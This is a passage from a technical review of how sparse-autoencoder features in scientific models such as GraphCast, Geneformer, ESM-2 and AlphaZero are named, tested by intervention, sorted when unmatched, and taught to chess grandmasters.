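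No pair passed when the second dictionary had fixed random directions, so Korznikov and colleagues' strictest baseline fails Li's test. That failure was almost certain, because a random direction is very unlikely to be close enough to a trained one. The test doesn't show whether soft-frozen dictionaries would also fail.

The same name may fit both features in a pair even when the pair fails the test. Li named features after the kinds of object they were mostly active on, and compared the names wherever both features in a pair had one. The names agreed for all 201 pairs that passed and for 29 of the 30 that failed. This is weak evidence, because only 64 of the 1,920 sampled features got names, but it suggests that a broad name such as "dog" can be right for two features that affect the model differently. The name should therefore go through its own prediction test again with the new feature,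 which may fit it less well. For example, Liu and colleagues trained five GraphCast dictionaries from different seeds, separately from MacMillan and Ouellette's. Each had a leading cyclone feature, but some of these features fitted the storms much better than others.

Better training may reduce the problem. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights when training dictionaries for a language model. With the penalty, more features reappeared across three seeds, and attempts to steer the model with a feature succeeded about twice as often. The average score of the descriptions hardly changed, so someone checking only that score would have missed the improvement.

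### Changing a storm inside GraphCast

An intervention tests whether the model uses the feature in the way its name implies. MacMillan and Ouellette tested cyclone feature 3243 on Hurricane Ida, starting from the weather at midday UTC on 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to strengthen quickly. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run GraphCast up to layer 8 and use the dictionary to rebuild the activity at each mesh point.
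2. Save the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to rebuild.
3. Multiply the activation of feature 3243 by 1 + γ and leave every other feature alone.
4. Rebuild the activity, add the saved error back, and run the remaining layers to get a forecast six hours ahead.
5. Feed the forecast back into GraphCast and repeat, for 40 steps or ten days.

Without step 2, the forecast would also change because of everything the dictionary misses. With it, the whole edit comes down to

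v′ = v + γ · α · d

where v is the original activity, α the feature's activation and d its direction. Setting γ to 0.1 strengthens the feature by 10%, and setting it to −0.5 halves it.

MacMillan and Ouellette tried seven values from −0.5 to 0.5. Higher values gave the forecast storm stronger winds and lower pressure. The storm kept roughly to its path and died out over land at every value except 0.5, where it grew out of control in a physically impossible way. Other tropical cyclones responded similarly.

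They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull from the pressure difference has to balance the outward forces on the circling air:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f · v

In this equation, g is gravity, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. For moderate edits, the winds calculated from the pressure closely matched those in the forecast, so changing the feature altered wind and pressure together in the right proportion. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that GraphCast's later layers might repair an unphysical edit, which may partly explain the match.

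This is good evidence that the feature affects storm strength, but it doesn't fully justify the name "tropical cyclone". Amplifying a feature for any fast-spinning air would probably strengthen a hurricane too. To decide between the two names, researchers would have to find the feature active in another kind of weather, such as a winter storm, and amplify it there. They should also change other features by a similar amount, to see how easily a hurricane responds to any disturbance.

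The measured effect of switching off a feature also depends on the location of the edit. In Noël's language-model experiments, position in the text explained 67% of the variation in this effect, more than the choice of feature and dictionary together. This is a reason to report GraphCast results for many storms at different stages, not only for a famous one.

### Switching off gene features

Kendiukhov tested 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of the single-cell model Geneformer. For each feature, he set its activation to zero in 200 cells, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output scores changed for each gene. Specificity is the change for genes on the feature's matching list divided by the change for all other genes. If the name had nothing to do with the feature's effect, specificity should be about 1.

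The median ratio was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10. The highest ratio, 114.5, was for feature 2035, which matches a list called "negative regulation of cell differentiation".

These results support the names less than they seem to. Switching off a feature directly changes the model's activity only at genes where the feature was active. Each feature was named after a list that overlapped with its most active genes, so switching it off disproportionately affects the genes on that list. The results would be the same if the list had the same genes but a different title. A stricter test would look only at genes where the feature was inactive, and compare those on the list with those not on it. In their protein work, Setlur and colleagues measured an effect further removed from the edit. Removing features with geometric names shifted ESM-2's predictions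 of which amino acids touch, in the direction the names implied.

When Kendiukhov repeated the test on 50 features of scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2. A mistake in the set-up probably caused this failure. Unlike Geneformer, scGPT takes the actual activity level of each gene as input, but the researchers hadn't saved those levels when they recorded the model's internal activity. They gave every gene a value of 1.0 instead, as if all genes were equally active. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against scGPT's names. Until someone repeats the test with real values, database matches are the only evidence for those names.

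### Comparing features with gene knockdowns

The Geneformer test shows only what happens when someone changes the model, so researchers have to change real cells to find out whether the features reflect how genes control each other.

Kendiukhov used published data from knockdown experiments, which reduced the activity of one gene at a time in K562 leukaemia cells. He chose 100 genes, with 20 altered cells for each. Forty-eight of the genes code for transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and the TRRUST database lists their known targets. He ran the altered cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activation differed from that in normal cells.

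At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model's features do respond when something happens to the cell. But the changed features matched the known targets of only three of the 48 transcription factors (MAX, PHB2 and SRF). If the matching test had a 5% false-positive rate, two or three factors would be expected to pass by chance.

Kendiukhov then trained a new dictionary on activity from K562 cells mixed with immune, kidney and lung cells. Five factors passed this time, but not MAX, PHB2 or SRF. No factor passed with both dictionaries, so even the few successes look like noise. He concludes that the problem is in Geneformer, not in the choice of cells for the dictionary.

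This is plausible, but the test could also miss real regulation. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets, and each knockdown changed only 2.5 features on average, so there was little to match. The result is better evidence that these features don't reliably indicate regulation than that Geneformer contains no information about it.

A feature can deserve a pathway's name without representing which gene regulates which. Suppose factor A turns on genes B and C. In normal cells, all three rise and fall together, so a model that predicts some genes from others can do better by treating them as a group. A feature that is active on all three matches the pathway, and switching it off disturbs the model's predictions for those genes. But regulation has a direction. Knocking down A lowers B and C, while knocking down B leaves A and C unchanged. The group feature can't distinguish these cases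 because it treats the three genes alike. The same feature could also form if A controlled nothing and a fourth gene controlled all three.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes a control for correlation between genes. It groups gene pairs by how strongly their activity is correlated, then shuffles the "regulator and target" labels only within each group. If the model still separates real regulatory pairs from shuffled ones, correlation alone can't explain the result. Without such a result, "cell-cycle genes" is a safer name for a feature than "cell-cycle control".

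### How the name "glycine" does on each test

Simon and Zou's feature 6581 is one of the three that best match the amino acid glycine, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.995, so the name "glycine" easily passes the prediction test. But it fails the random-weight control, because the shuffled version of ESM-2 also has features for single amino acids.

The evidence from the intervention is mixed. Simon and Zou used a short artificial protein with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later. When they strengthened feature 6581 at the glycine, the model's prediction changed for that position but not for the hidden amino acid. This fits the name, but the glycine was already in the model's input, so the feature may do little more than pass that input on.

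Feature 4616 is also active on glycines, especially those that come at every third position, as in collagen. When Simon and Zou strengthened it at the same visible glycine, the model also became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position, which they hadn't altered. Someone who looked only at which amino acids the feature marks might name it "glycine" too, but that is too broad, and "glycine repeating every third position" is much better.

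The name "glycine" can stay for feature 6581, with a note that the same kind of feature appears in an untrained network. Both the activation pattern and the intervention support the longer name for feature 4616. Neither name should be assumed to hold for other dictionaries until someone has retrained with a new seed and found the features again.

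## Sorting features that match nothing known

Even after a long search, most features in a protein dictionary match no database entry. An unmatched feature might be a discovery, but three more ordinary explanations need to be ruled out first. The concept may be well known but missing from the database. The feature may be a finer or broader version of a concept in the database. Or it may be an artefact of the model's architecture, the training data or the autoencoder.

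| Group | What puts a feature here | What moves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | Another database or a paper describes the same pattern in the same places | The feature is also active in many places where that pattern is absent |
| Finer or broader version | Adding or dropping a condition turns a failed match into a good one | The new match fails on new data |
| Artefact | The feature follows the model's layout, or appears in a network with random weights | The feature still tracks the subject when the suspected cause is held constant |
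| Candidate for something new | The feature passes the other checks and predicts a measurement made outside the model | A simpler quantity predicts the measurement equally well, or an experiment fails |

It makes sense to do the cheapest checks first:

1. See whether people or a model can predict the feature's activations from its exemplars. If they can't, leave the feature unsorted.
2. Look for artefacts, using the random-weight control, a retrained dictionary and maps of average activation.
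3. Look at the precision and recall of the closest failed matches, and try finer and broader versions of those concepts.
4. Search other databases and the literature.
5. Test whether the feature predicts something measured, on new data, better than simple quantities do.
6. Run an experiment.

The forum post *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* divides unannotated features in a similar way, but lists mixed features and failed interpretations separately. Mixed features, which respond to several unrelated things, can be grouped with the artefacts, since a different dictionary might split them. A failed interpretation only means nobody has worked out what the feature represents yet. The post recommends allowing the label "currently unknown", which is better than forcing such a feature into a group.

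A written description alone shouldn't move a feature between groups. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structures of molecules, warns that a description can sound coherent and still be false. For example, it might mention a motif at the tail end of proteins when the feature is also active at the front. The paper's method therefore turns each description into a prediction that could fail. It also includes a filter that cuts the number of features evaluated for each interpretable one found by a factor of about 4.4, but misses nearly half of the interpretable features.

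### Known concepts missing from the database

Simon and Zou found missing Swiss-Prot labels by examining apparent false positives. One protein strongly activated feature 939 but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, although InterPro lists the motif. Every other protein that strongly activated the feature had the label, and the region around the active position in the unlabelled protein closely resembled the labelled motifs. Feature 436 is active across about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a family of protein-cutting enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein for which InterPro lists the domain but Swiss-Prot does not.

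The InterPro match shows only that the motif or domain is somewhere in each protein. The evidence for its exact position still comes from the feature and from the resemblance to labelled proteins. Agreement with InterPro is also weaker evidence than an experiment, as are Swiss-Prot labels based on sequence.

Both features already matched something known and had names, though, and only one protein's label was missing. This is the easy case, because the labelled proteins show what the missing label should be.

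Simon and Zou's third, harder example is a feature for sugar-attaching enzymes (numbered 9046 in their text and 9047 in a figure), which is mostly active in proteins without marked binding sites. One protein has marked sites for magnesium and a sugar compound called UDP-GlcNAc, and each site is right next to a position where the feature is active. They used this spacing to suggest binding sites in an unlabelled protein.

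Nobody has confirmed these sites, and Simon and Zou say that more work is needed. Only one protein is labelled, so the spacing could be a coincidence. Researchers could test the sites by replacing the suggested amino acids and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar. Until then, the feature's name should be no more specific than "active next to possible UDP-sugar binding sites".

Sometimes a database lacks a concept entirely. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for the beta-strand helix that activates feature 8386, although biologists know the shape well. Searching Swiss-Prot further can't help name such a feature.

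### Searching more widely

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automate the wider search in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. Their pipeline combines more than 20 annotation sources with structural alignment and written descriptions.

Some sources use hierarchical codes, which help with features that are broader than any single label. CATH sorts protein domains by structure into classes, architectures, topologies and superfamilies, from general to specific. If a feature finds every domain in four equally large superfamilies that share a topology, it has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4 against any one of those superfamilies. It would therefore fail an F1 cut-off of 0.5, although it could score 1 against the topology.

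Structural alignment helps when no source has a suitable label. It superimposes the regions where the feature is active in different proteins. If they line up closely, the feature responds to a consistent shape, which is a good reason to keep studying it but doesn't provide a name.

The search found at least 491 missing CATH topology labels. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) were structurally consistent in unannotated proteins from environmental DNA, which allowed Silberg and colleagues to match at least 8,077 of those proteins to characterised ones. These results show that features can help to annotate proteins, but not how many unmatched features a wider search can name, because the 491 labels are for proteins and the 615 features may include some that already had names. To measure that, researchers would also have to run an untrained dictionary through the same sources.

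A study of whole proteins shows how easily people can mistake a missing label for a discovery. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey examined about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. In ESM-2's internal activity, about 90 of them lay far from every protein with a known function and formed 31 small clusters, as undiscovered families might. But 94% of the 600 had a near-identical match in the full sequence databases, and only 32 had no known relative. Only seven of the 90 were among those 32, and chance alone would give about five. None of the 32 had a new fold.

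However, 82% of the matches were themselves labelled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", so they didn't help with naming. A feature can likewise match one of the many InterPro families of unknown function, in which case it counts as matched but its label explains nothing.

### Finer and broader versions of known concepts

A failed match can still be informative if its precision and recall are reported separately. Suppose a database marks 1,000 sites of some kind, and three features all fall below the F1 cut-off of 0.5:

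| Feature | Active sites | Active sites with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Finer version |
| B | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | Broader version |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Only a partial overlap |

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found many features like A in a larger version of ESM-2. The model had several features for helices, including ones for the start of a helix, for helices buried inside the protein and for helices of a certain length. Measured against the label "helix", each would have high precision and low recall.

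Feature 0 in Biohub's *ESMC SAE Features* responds mainly to the Nudix box, but also to similar acidic motifs that bind magnesium in other proteins. "Acidic metal-binding motif" therefore seems a better name than "Nudix box", because it covers both.

Nearly every feature is a finer version of some category, even if that category is as broad as "protein", so researchers should assign a feature to this group only after stating the extra condition and checking it on new data. If the proposed name is "buried helix", the feature should be active on buried helices in new proteins and inactive on exposed ones. If it isn't, it goes back to being unsorted.

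### Artefacts

The clearest artefacts are in GraphCast, where MacMillan and Ouellette found features that follow the model's own mesh. They call these features grid-locked.

GraphCast's mesh starts with the 12 corners of an icosahedron. The program repeatedly adds a point in the middle of every edge and keeps the connections from each round, so the earlier points have long-distance links that most others lack. A network could easily learn to treat points with and without these links differently.

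MacMillan and Ouellette recognised grid-locked features from maps of average activation. Storms and fronts move, so they blur in a long average, but the mesh stays in place and its regular pattern shows up. Coastlines and mountains could also produce a fixed pattern, because they don't move either. A stricter check would compare a feature's activation at the well-connected points with its activation at their immediate neighbours, which have nearly the same weather. If the activation is consistently stronger at the well-connected points, the feature is responding to the mesh.

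A model's output can still depend on an artefact. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether grid-locked features harm the forecasts, since the model may need to treat points with different connections differently. Switching off such a feature might well make a forecast worse, so an intervention can't show whether it is an artefact.

In proteins, the ends of the chain can cause similar confusion. When Adams and colleagues looked for features that predict disordered regions, the top feature in an early layer responded to the start of the protein. Many proteins begin with a disordered stretch, so the feature predicts disorder fairly well without representing it. Testing the feature on proteins with a well-ordered start would show whether it responds to disorder or to position.

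The number of layers a feature persists through may be another clue. Kendiukhov followed the first-layer features of Geneformer through later layers by comparing their directions. Of those that lasted three layers or fewer, 59.6% matched a gene list, compared with 3.7% of those that lasted four to ten. The persistent features might represent something general that the model needs throughout, such as how active a gene is. Kendiukhov doesn't test this, but comparing the persistent features with technical quantities before looking for new biology would be sensible.

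### Being active alongside named features

About half of Geneformer's features match nothing in the gene databases Kendiukhov used. He ran two tests on four of the layers to check whether these features were noise.

First, he grouped the unmatched features by how much their top 20 genes overlapped. Only 2–3% formed groups of their own, including groups for ribosomal proteins and for assembling parts of mitochondria. Both are textbook biology, so these features probably represent known concepts that the database comparison missed.

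Then he tested whether unmatched features are active together with matched ones. For each pair of features, he compared how often they are active at the same place with how often this would happen by chance:

PMI = log₂(P(both active) / (P(first active) × P(second active)))

If two features are each active at 1% of places, they would coincide by chance at 0.01% of places. If they coincide at 0.08%, the PMI is log₂ 8, or 3. A clustering program then used these scores to sort the features into modules. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unmatched features shared a module with matched features.

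This is weak evidence that the unmatched features are biological, because the test could hardly have come out differently. Each layer has about 4,600 features and only 6 to 12 modules, so a typical module has hundreds of members. With so many matched features, practically every module will include some. Sharing a module with a matched feature therefore means little more than being in a module, which is true of 96–99.5% of all features.

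Kendiukhov acknowledges this problem. He adds that features may be active together for statistical reasons, and that he did no perturbation experiments on the unmatched features. He concludes only that most of the unmatched features are not random noise. A control, such as the same clustering on a Geneformer with random weights, would make even that conclusion more convincing.

A feature's effects on particular other features are more informative than its membership of a huge module. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, switched off one feature at a time and recorded which later features changed. When he chose which features to switch off based on their annotations, 51–69% of the links joined features that shared a database term. For 20 features chosen at random, the figure was 22–26%, still at least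 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Part of the drop may occur because a feature without any terms can't share one.

Unmatched features also seem to matter a lot to the model's computation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced the whole circuit from layer 5 of Geneformer and found that unannotated features with many connections dominate it, so a study of only annotated features would miss them. But *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* points out that a well-connected feature may represent a technical property of the data. Its connections therefore don't make it a candidate for new biology.

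### Features that predict something but have no known function

An unmatched feature becomes a serious candidate when it predicts a measurement that nobody used to find it. Adams and colleagues looked for such features by averaging each feature's activation over the whole protein and fitting a linear model to properties such as heat resistance or location in the cell:

score = b + w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

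Each a is a feature's average activation, and each w is a weight learned from the data. The researchers then inspected the features with the largest weights.

Several of these features corresponded to known mechanisms. Features for nuclear localisation signals, short sequences that direct a protein into the nucleus, were among the best predictors that a protein belongs there. One responds to two clusters of positively charged amino acids, even when the linker between them varies in length. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists hadn't known about these signals, the features would have given them a strong hypothesis to test.

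*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same reasoning for images. New findings can't be checked against known answers, so the paper tests whether autoencoders can rediscover concepts that people already know. The test is sensible, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. Known concepts tend to be the conspicuous ones, and researchers recognise a concept more easily when they already know it.

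The best-known candidate from this work is feature 3154 in layer 28, which helps predict whether a protein is in a membrane. It is mostly active on long runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody knows why these should matter. Adams and colleagues suggest the feature could reflect a bias in the training data, a limitation of the autoencoder or of ESM-2, or a mechanism that biologists haven't discovered.

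The feature may also just be picking up the protein's composition, since alanine is common in the helices that cross membranes. Similarly, the most important middle-layer features for heat resistance mostly recognised single amino acids. Before treating feature 3154 as a candidate mechanism, researchers should check whether it still improves the prediction once the model also has the protein's alanine content and number of membrane helices.

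As with database matches, some of these predictions will succeed by chance, so candidates need a second dataset, preferably one with unrelated proteins.

### No confirmed discovery so far

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have confirmed that an unmatched feature represents a previously unknown concept. Features 939 and 436 filled gaps in the records of known concepts. The interpretation of feature 3154 is still a hypothesis, and so are the candidate stabilising amino acids in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*. Gujral, who led another study of protein features, told MIT News that researchers might learn new biology this way once the models are much more powerful.

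*Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* ranks possible results on six levels. The highest is a prediction of an unknown biological fact that holds up in an experiment chosen before anyone knows the outcome. For feature 3154, researchers could select a set of membrane proteins with alanine runs and make two kinds of change to each. One would reduce the feature's activation, and the other would leave the activation unchanged but alter the protein's helices and water-repelling surface by a similar amount. If only the first kind moved proteins out of the membrane, the feature would be tracking something that composition doesn't explain.

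### Are sparse autoencoders good at finding unknowns?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAE features are useful for finding unknown concepts, even though they often do badly with known ones. In one study they cite, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better across 113 text tasks than classifiers trained on the language model's own activity. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues find these results unsurprising because features only partly rebuild the model's activity, so they contain less information, and someone who already knows the concept can train a classifier for it or just ask the model.

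The same weakness appears in DNA models. *LAMBDA* tested Evo 2's prophage feature as a detector and found it clean in some genomes and noisy in others. The feature's average score was 0.636, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. But the autoencoder found the feature without being told about prophages, while training the classifier required someone to decide to look for them.

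For unknown concepts, Peng and colleagues point to a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the text, selected features that predicted how many people clicked, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful. The features didn't have to be reliable, because a language model can use the description to mark the concept in the headlines directly, and the researchers can then test it without using the feature again.

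That safeguard is the weak point of the argument outside text, because it requires a concept that someone can put into words and a way to mark it in new data. A language model can mark "surprise" in a headline, but if a protein feature has no name, the only way to find more examples may be to run the feature itself. So the argument is weakest for concepts that are new to everyone and strongest for familiar concepts in unexpected places, which Peng and colleagues count as "unknown".

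Autoencoders may also miss undiscovered concepts. These are probably rare, and in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, autoencoders recovered mostly common features. Automated searches through thousands of features also produce false leads, so *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* recommends held-out data and stopping rules fixed in advance. The post leaves open whether interpretability produces better hypotheses than ordinary biological screening for the same time and money.

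Autoencoders can still be used for discovery, but they are better suited to fields where testing a candidate is cheap. A biologist who can screen hundreds of mutated proteins at once can use a list in which most candidates are wrong. If there is only enough money for one experiment, a feature that nobody can explain would be a poor choice to test.

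## Teaching people unnamed chess concepts by example

Chess is a good subject for testing whether people can learn a concept that has no name. Programs can compute most ordinary chess concepts exactly, so researchers can see how much of a model those concepts explain. They can then teach players about the part those concepts don't explain, and test the lesson by asking the players to find moves.

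### Labels that a program can compute

A few lines of code can check whether a knight is on the square f3, or whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. Unlike the labels in a protein database, the labels this code produces are never missing.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used such labels to score sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. The model had learned from the written moves of 16 million games, without any boards. They checked 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and calculated two scores:

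- **Coverage** takes the best F1 that any single feature reaches for each property, and averages these over all the properties.
- **Reconstruction** first finds the features that have a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. It marks a property as present whenever any of its features is active, then compares the resulting board with the real one by F1, using new games.

| | Coverage | Reconstruction |
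|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Probes trained on the labels | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The trained network's two scores differ so much because several precise features can together detect most of the knights on f3, for example, even though each feature misses many of them. The probes show that the network holds more information about the board than the autoencoder's features capture.

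The features also tend to depend on whose turn it is, so a name like "my king is pinned" fits them better than "the white king is pinned". Someone who tested only the second name would find it wrong about half the time.

Chess programs also contain ready-made formulas for harder concepts, such as king safety. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. They used parts of the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 concepts of their own. For each concept they trained a probe on the network's activity z at one layer:

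estimate = w · z + b

For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used a logistic probe, like the one for cyclones in GraphCast. A penalty on the size of the probe's weights kept most of them at zero. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training, with the raw input and the untrained network as baselines.

Many human concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, prediction accuracy typically stopped rising by the tenth of 20 blocks of layers. The later blocks were therefore either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into factors without using labels, and most of those in later layers remained unexplained.

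### Making a concept vector from lines of play

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in those later layers and teach them to grandmasters. Each concept is a direction in the network's activity, like a feature, but it is calculated separately rather than taken from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

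The calculation uses AlphaZero's search. From a starting position, the program explores possible moves and replies, and settles on one line of play. The search also leaves behind lines that it judged to be worse. Schut and colleagues look for a vector v that scores the positions along the chosen line higher than those along a worse one:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

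Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same depth in the worse line. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours vectors with few non-zero entries. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every inequality. A working version has to demand some minimum gap between the two lines. The following invented example has only two numbers of activity and demands a gap of at least 1:

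| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After the second move | (5, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, −2) |

If v = (a, b), the conditions are 2a + b ≥ 1 and 4a − 2b ≥ 1. The solution is (0.5, 0), which meets both and has entries that sum to 0.5. The vector (0.4, 0.2) also meets both, but its entries sum to 0.6. The solution gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 2.5, and the worse line 0.5 and 0.5. The second number gets no weight because the first separates the lines by itself.

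Schut and colleagues add more conditions by comparing the chosen line with several worse ones that branch off at different depths. They reverse the inequalities to find concepts that the chosen line avoids, such as a plan that prevents the loss of a piece. They also leave out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be meaningless.

To find more examples of a concept, they run the search on other positions and keep those where v ranks the chosen line above the worse one at every depth. They call these positions prototypes. Unlike the exemplars of a sparse autoencoder feature, a prototype includes a plan as well as a position, so a diagram of the starting position alone would leave out most of the concept.

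Finding a vector that fits is weak evidence of a concept. One of the layers used has 16,384 numbers, so some vector will almost always satisfy a few dozen conditions. Some positions would also qualify as prototypes of a meaningless vector by luck. If each of five comparisons were a coin toss, one position in 32 would pass all five. Most of the work is therefore in filtering the candidate vectors.

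### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the differences in their choices probably involve things that AlphaZero learned late in training.

The next filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples:

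1. Collect prototypes of the concept and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Choose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. It has to be the latest version that agrees with the teacher, the finished AlphaZero, on the best move in fewer than 20% of cases.
3. Train the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the test set.

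In symbols, the third step minimises

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where x runs over the training positions, π(x) is a network's list of move probabilities, and KL is a measure of the difference between two such lists that is zero when they are identical. For comparison, another student trains on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

For concepts that survived, students needed only 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to match a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But these students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the prototypes being better training material in general, not from the particular concept.

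The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions along which each set of activity varies. They then measured how well the first k directions from each set could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are directions from human games, the aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the weights β and γ are chosen to minimize each error. In the toy example, suppose the main human direction is (0.6, 0.8) and AlphaZero's is (0.8, 0.6). Approximating v = (0.5, 0) leaves an error of at least 0.16 with the human direction and 0.09 with AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference, 0.07, so v passes. A real concept had to have a positive score for every k tested, and 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed. Of every 1,000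 vectors, about 24 passed the teaching test and 17 passed both tests.

A positive score suggests that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, but it is weak evidence that the concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games had an advantage in rebuilding them. Grandmasters may also understand an idea that rarely comes up in their own games.

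### A queen move that gives up an attack

One of the prototypes shows why these concepts are hard to name. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king on f8, whose defences are weakened. Schut and colleagues expect most players to try to break through with Rxh5, a rook capture on h5.

AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 so that White can regroup its pieces on the queenside, the other half of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and is slow enough that Black has time to prepare. But according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

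At each depth, the concept vector gives higher scores to the positions that follow Qc1 than to those in the worse lines. The scores don't show why those positions are better. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

That description would help a player very little, because moving pieces from one side of the board to the other is a familiar idea. The hard part is knowing when to do it while an attack is already under way. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people here, because people have firm expectations about which ideas suit which positions. If so, the examples have to teach when to use the plan as well as the plan itself. Near misses, such as similar positions in which Rxh5 does win, would be especially useful, but the lessons used only prototypes.

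### Lessons for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's top grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four new ones after it. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved puzzles without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
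3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases. The players were given no verbal explanation of the concepts and were not told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
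| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The players liked many of the ideas, calling them "clever" and "something new", but also found some "not natural" and very complicated. One concept involves quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice, and one player's score on it improved from zero to two out of four. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3.

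The detour matters because White later gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but without that weakness White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White quietly moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king.

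Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what these two puzzles have in common. To help describe the concept, they built a graph relating AlphaZero's concepts to human ones. The graph linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Both ideas fit the puzzles, but they also fit a great many other positions, so they would not lead anyone to the bishop move.

### What else could explain the improvement

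All four players improved, which would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Schut and colleagues describe the study as only a proof of concept and say the sample is small because they wanted people at the limit of human knowledge.

They also report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but their own counts can't produce an error that small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error must therefore be at least 0.32, which makes the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors, not seven. This could still be significant if the 13 results were independent, but they came from only four people.

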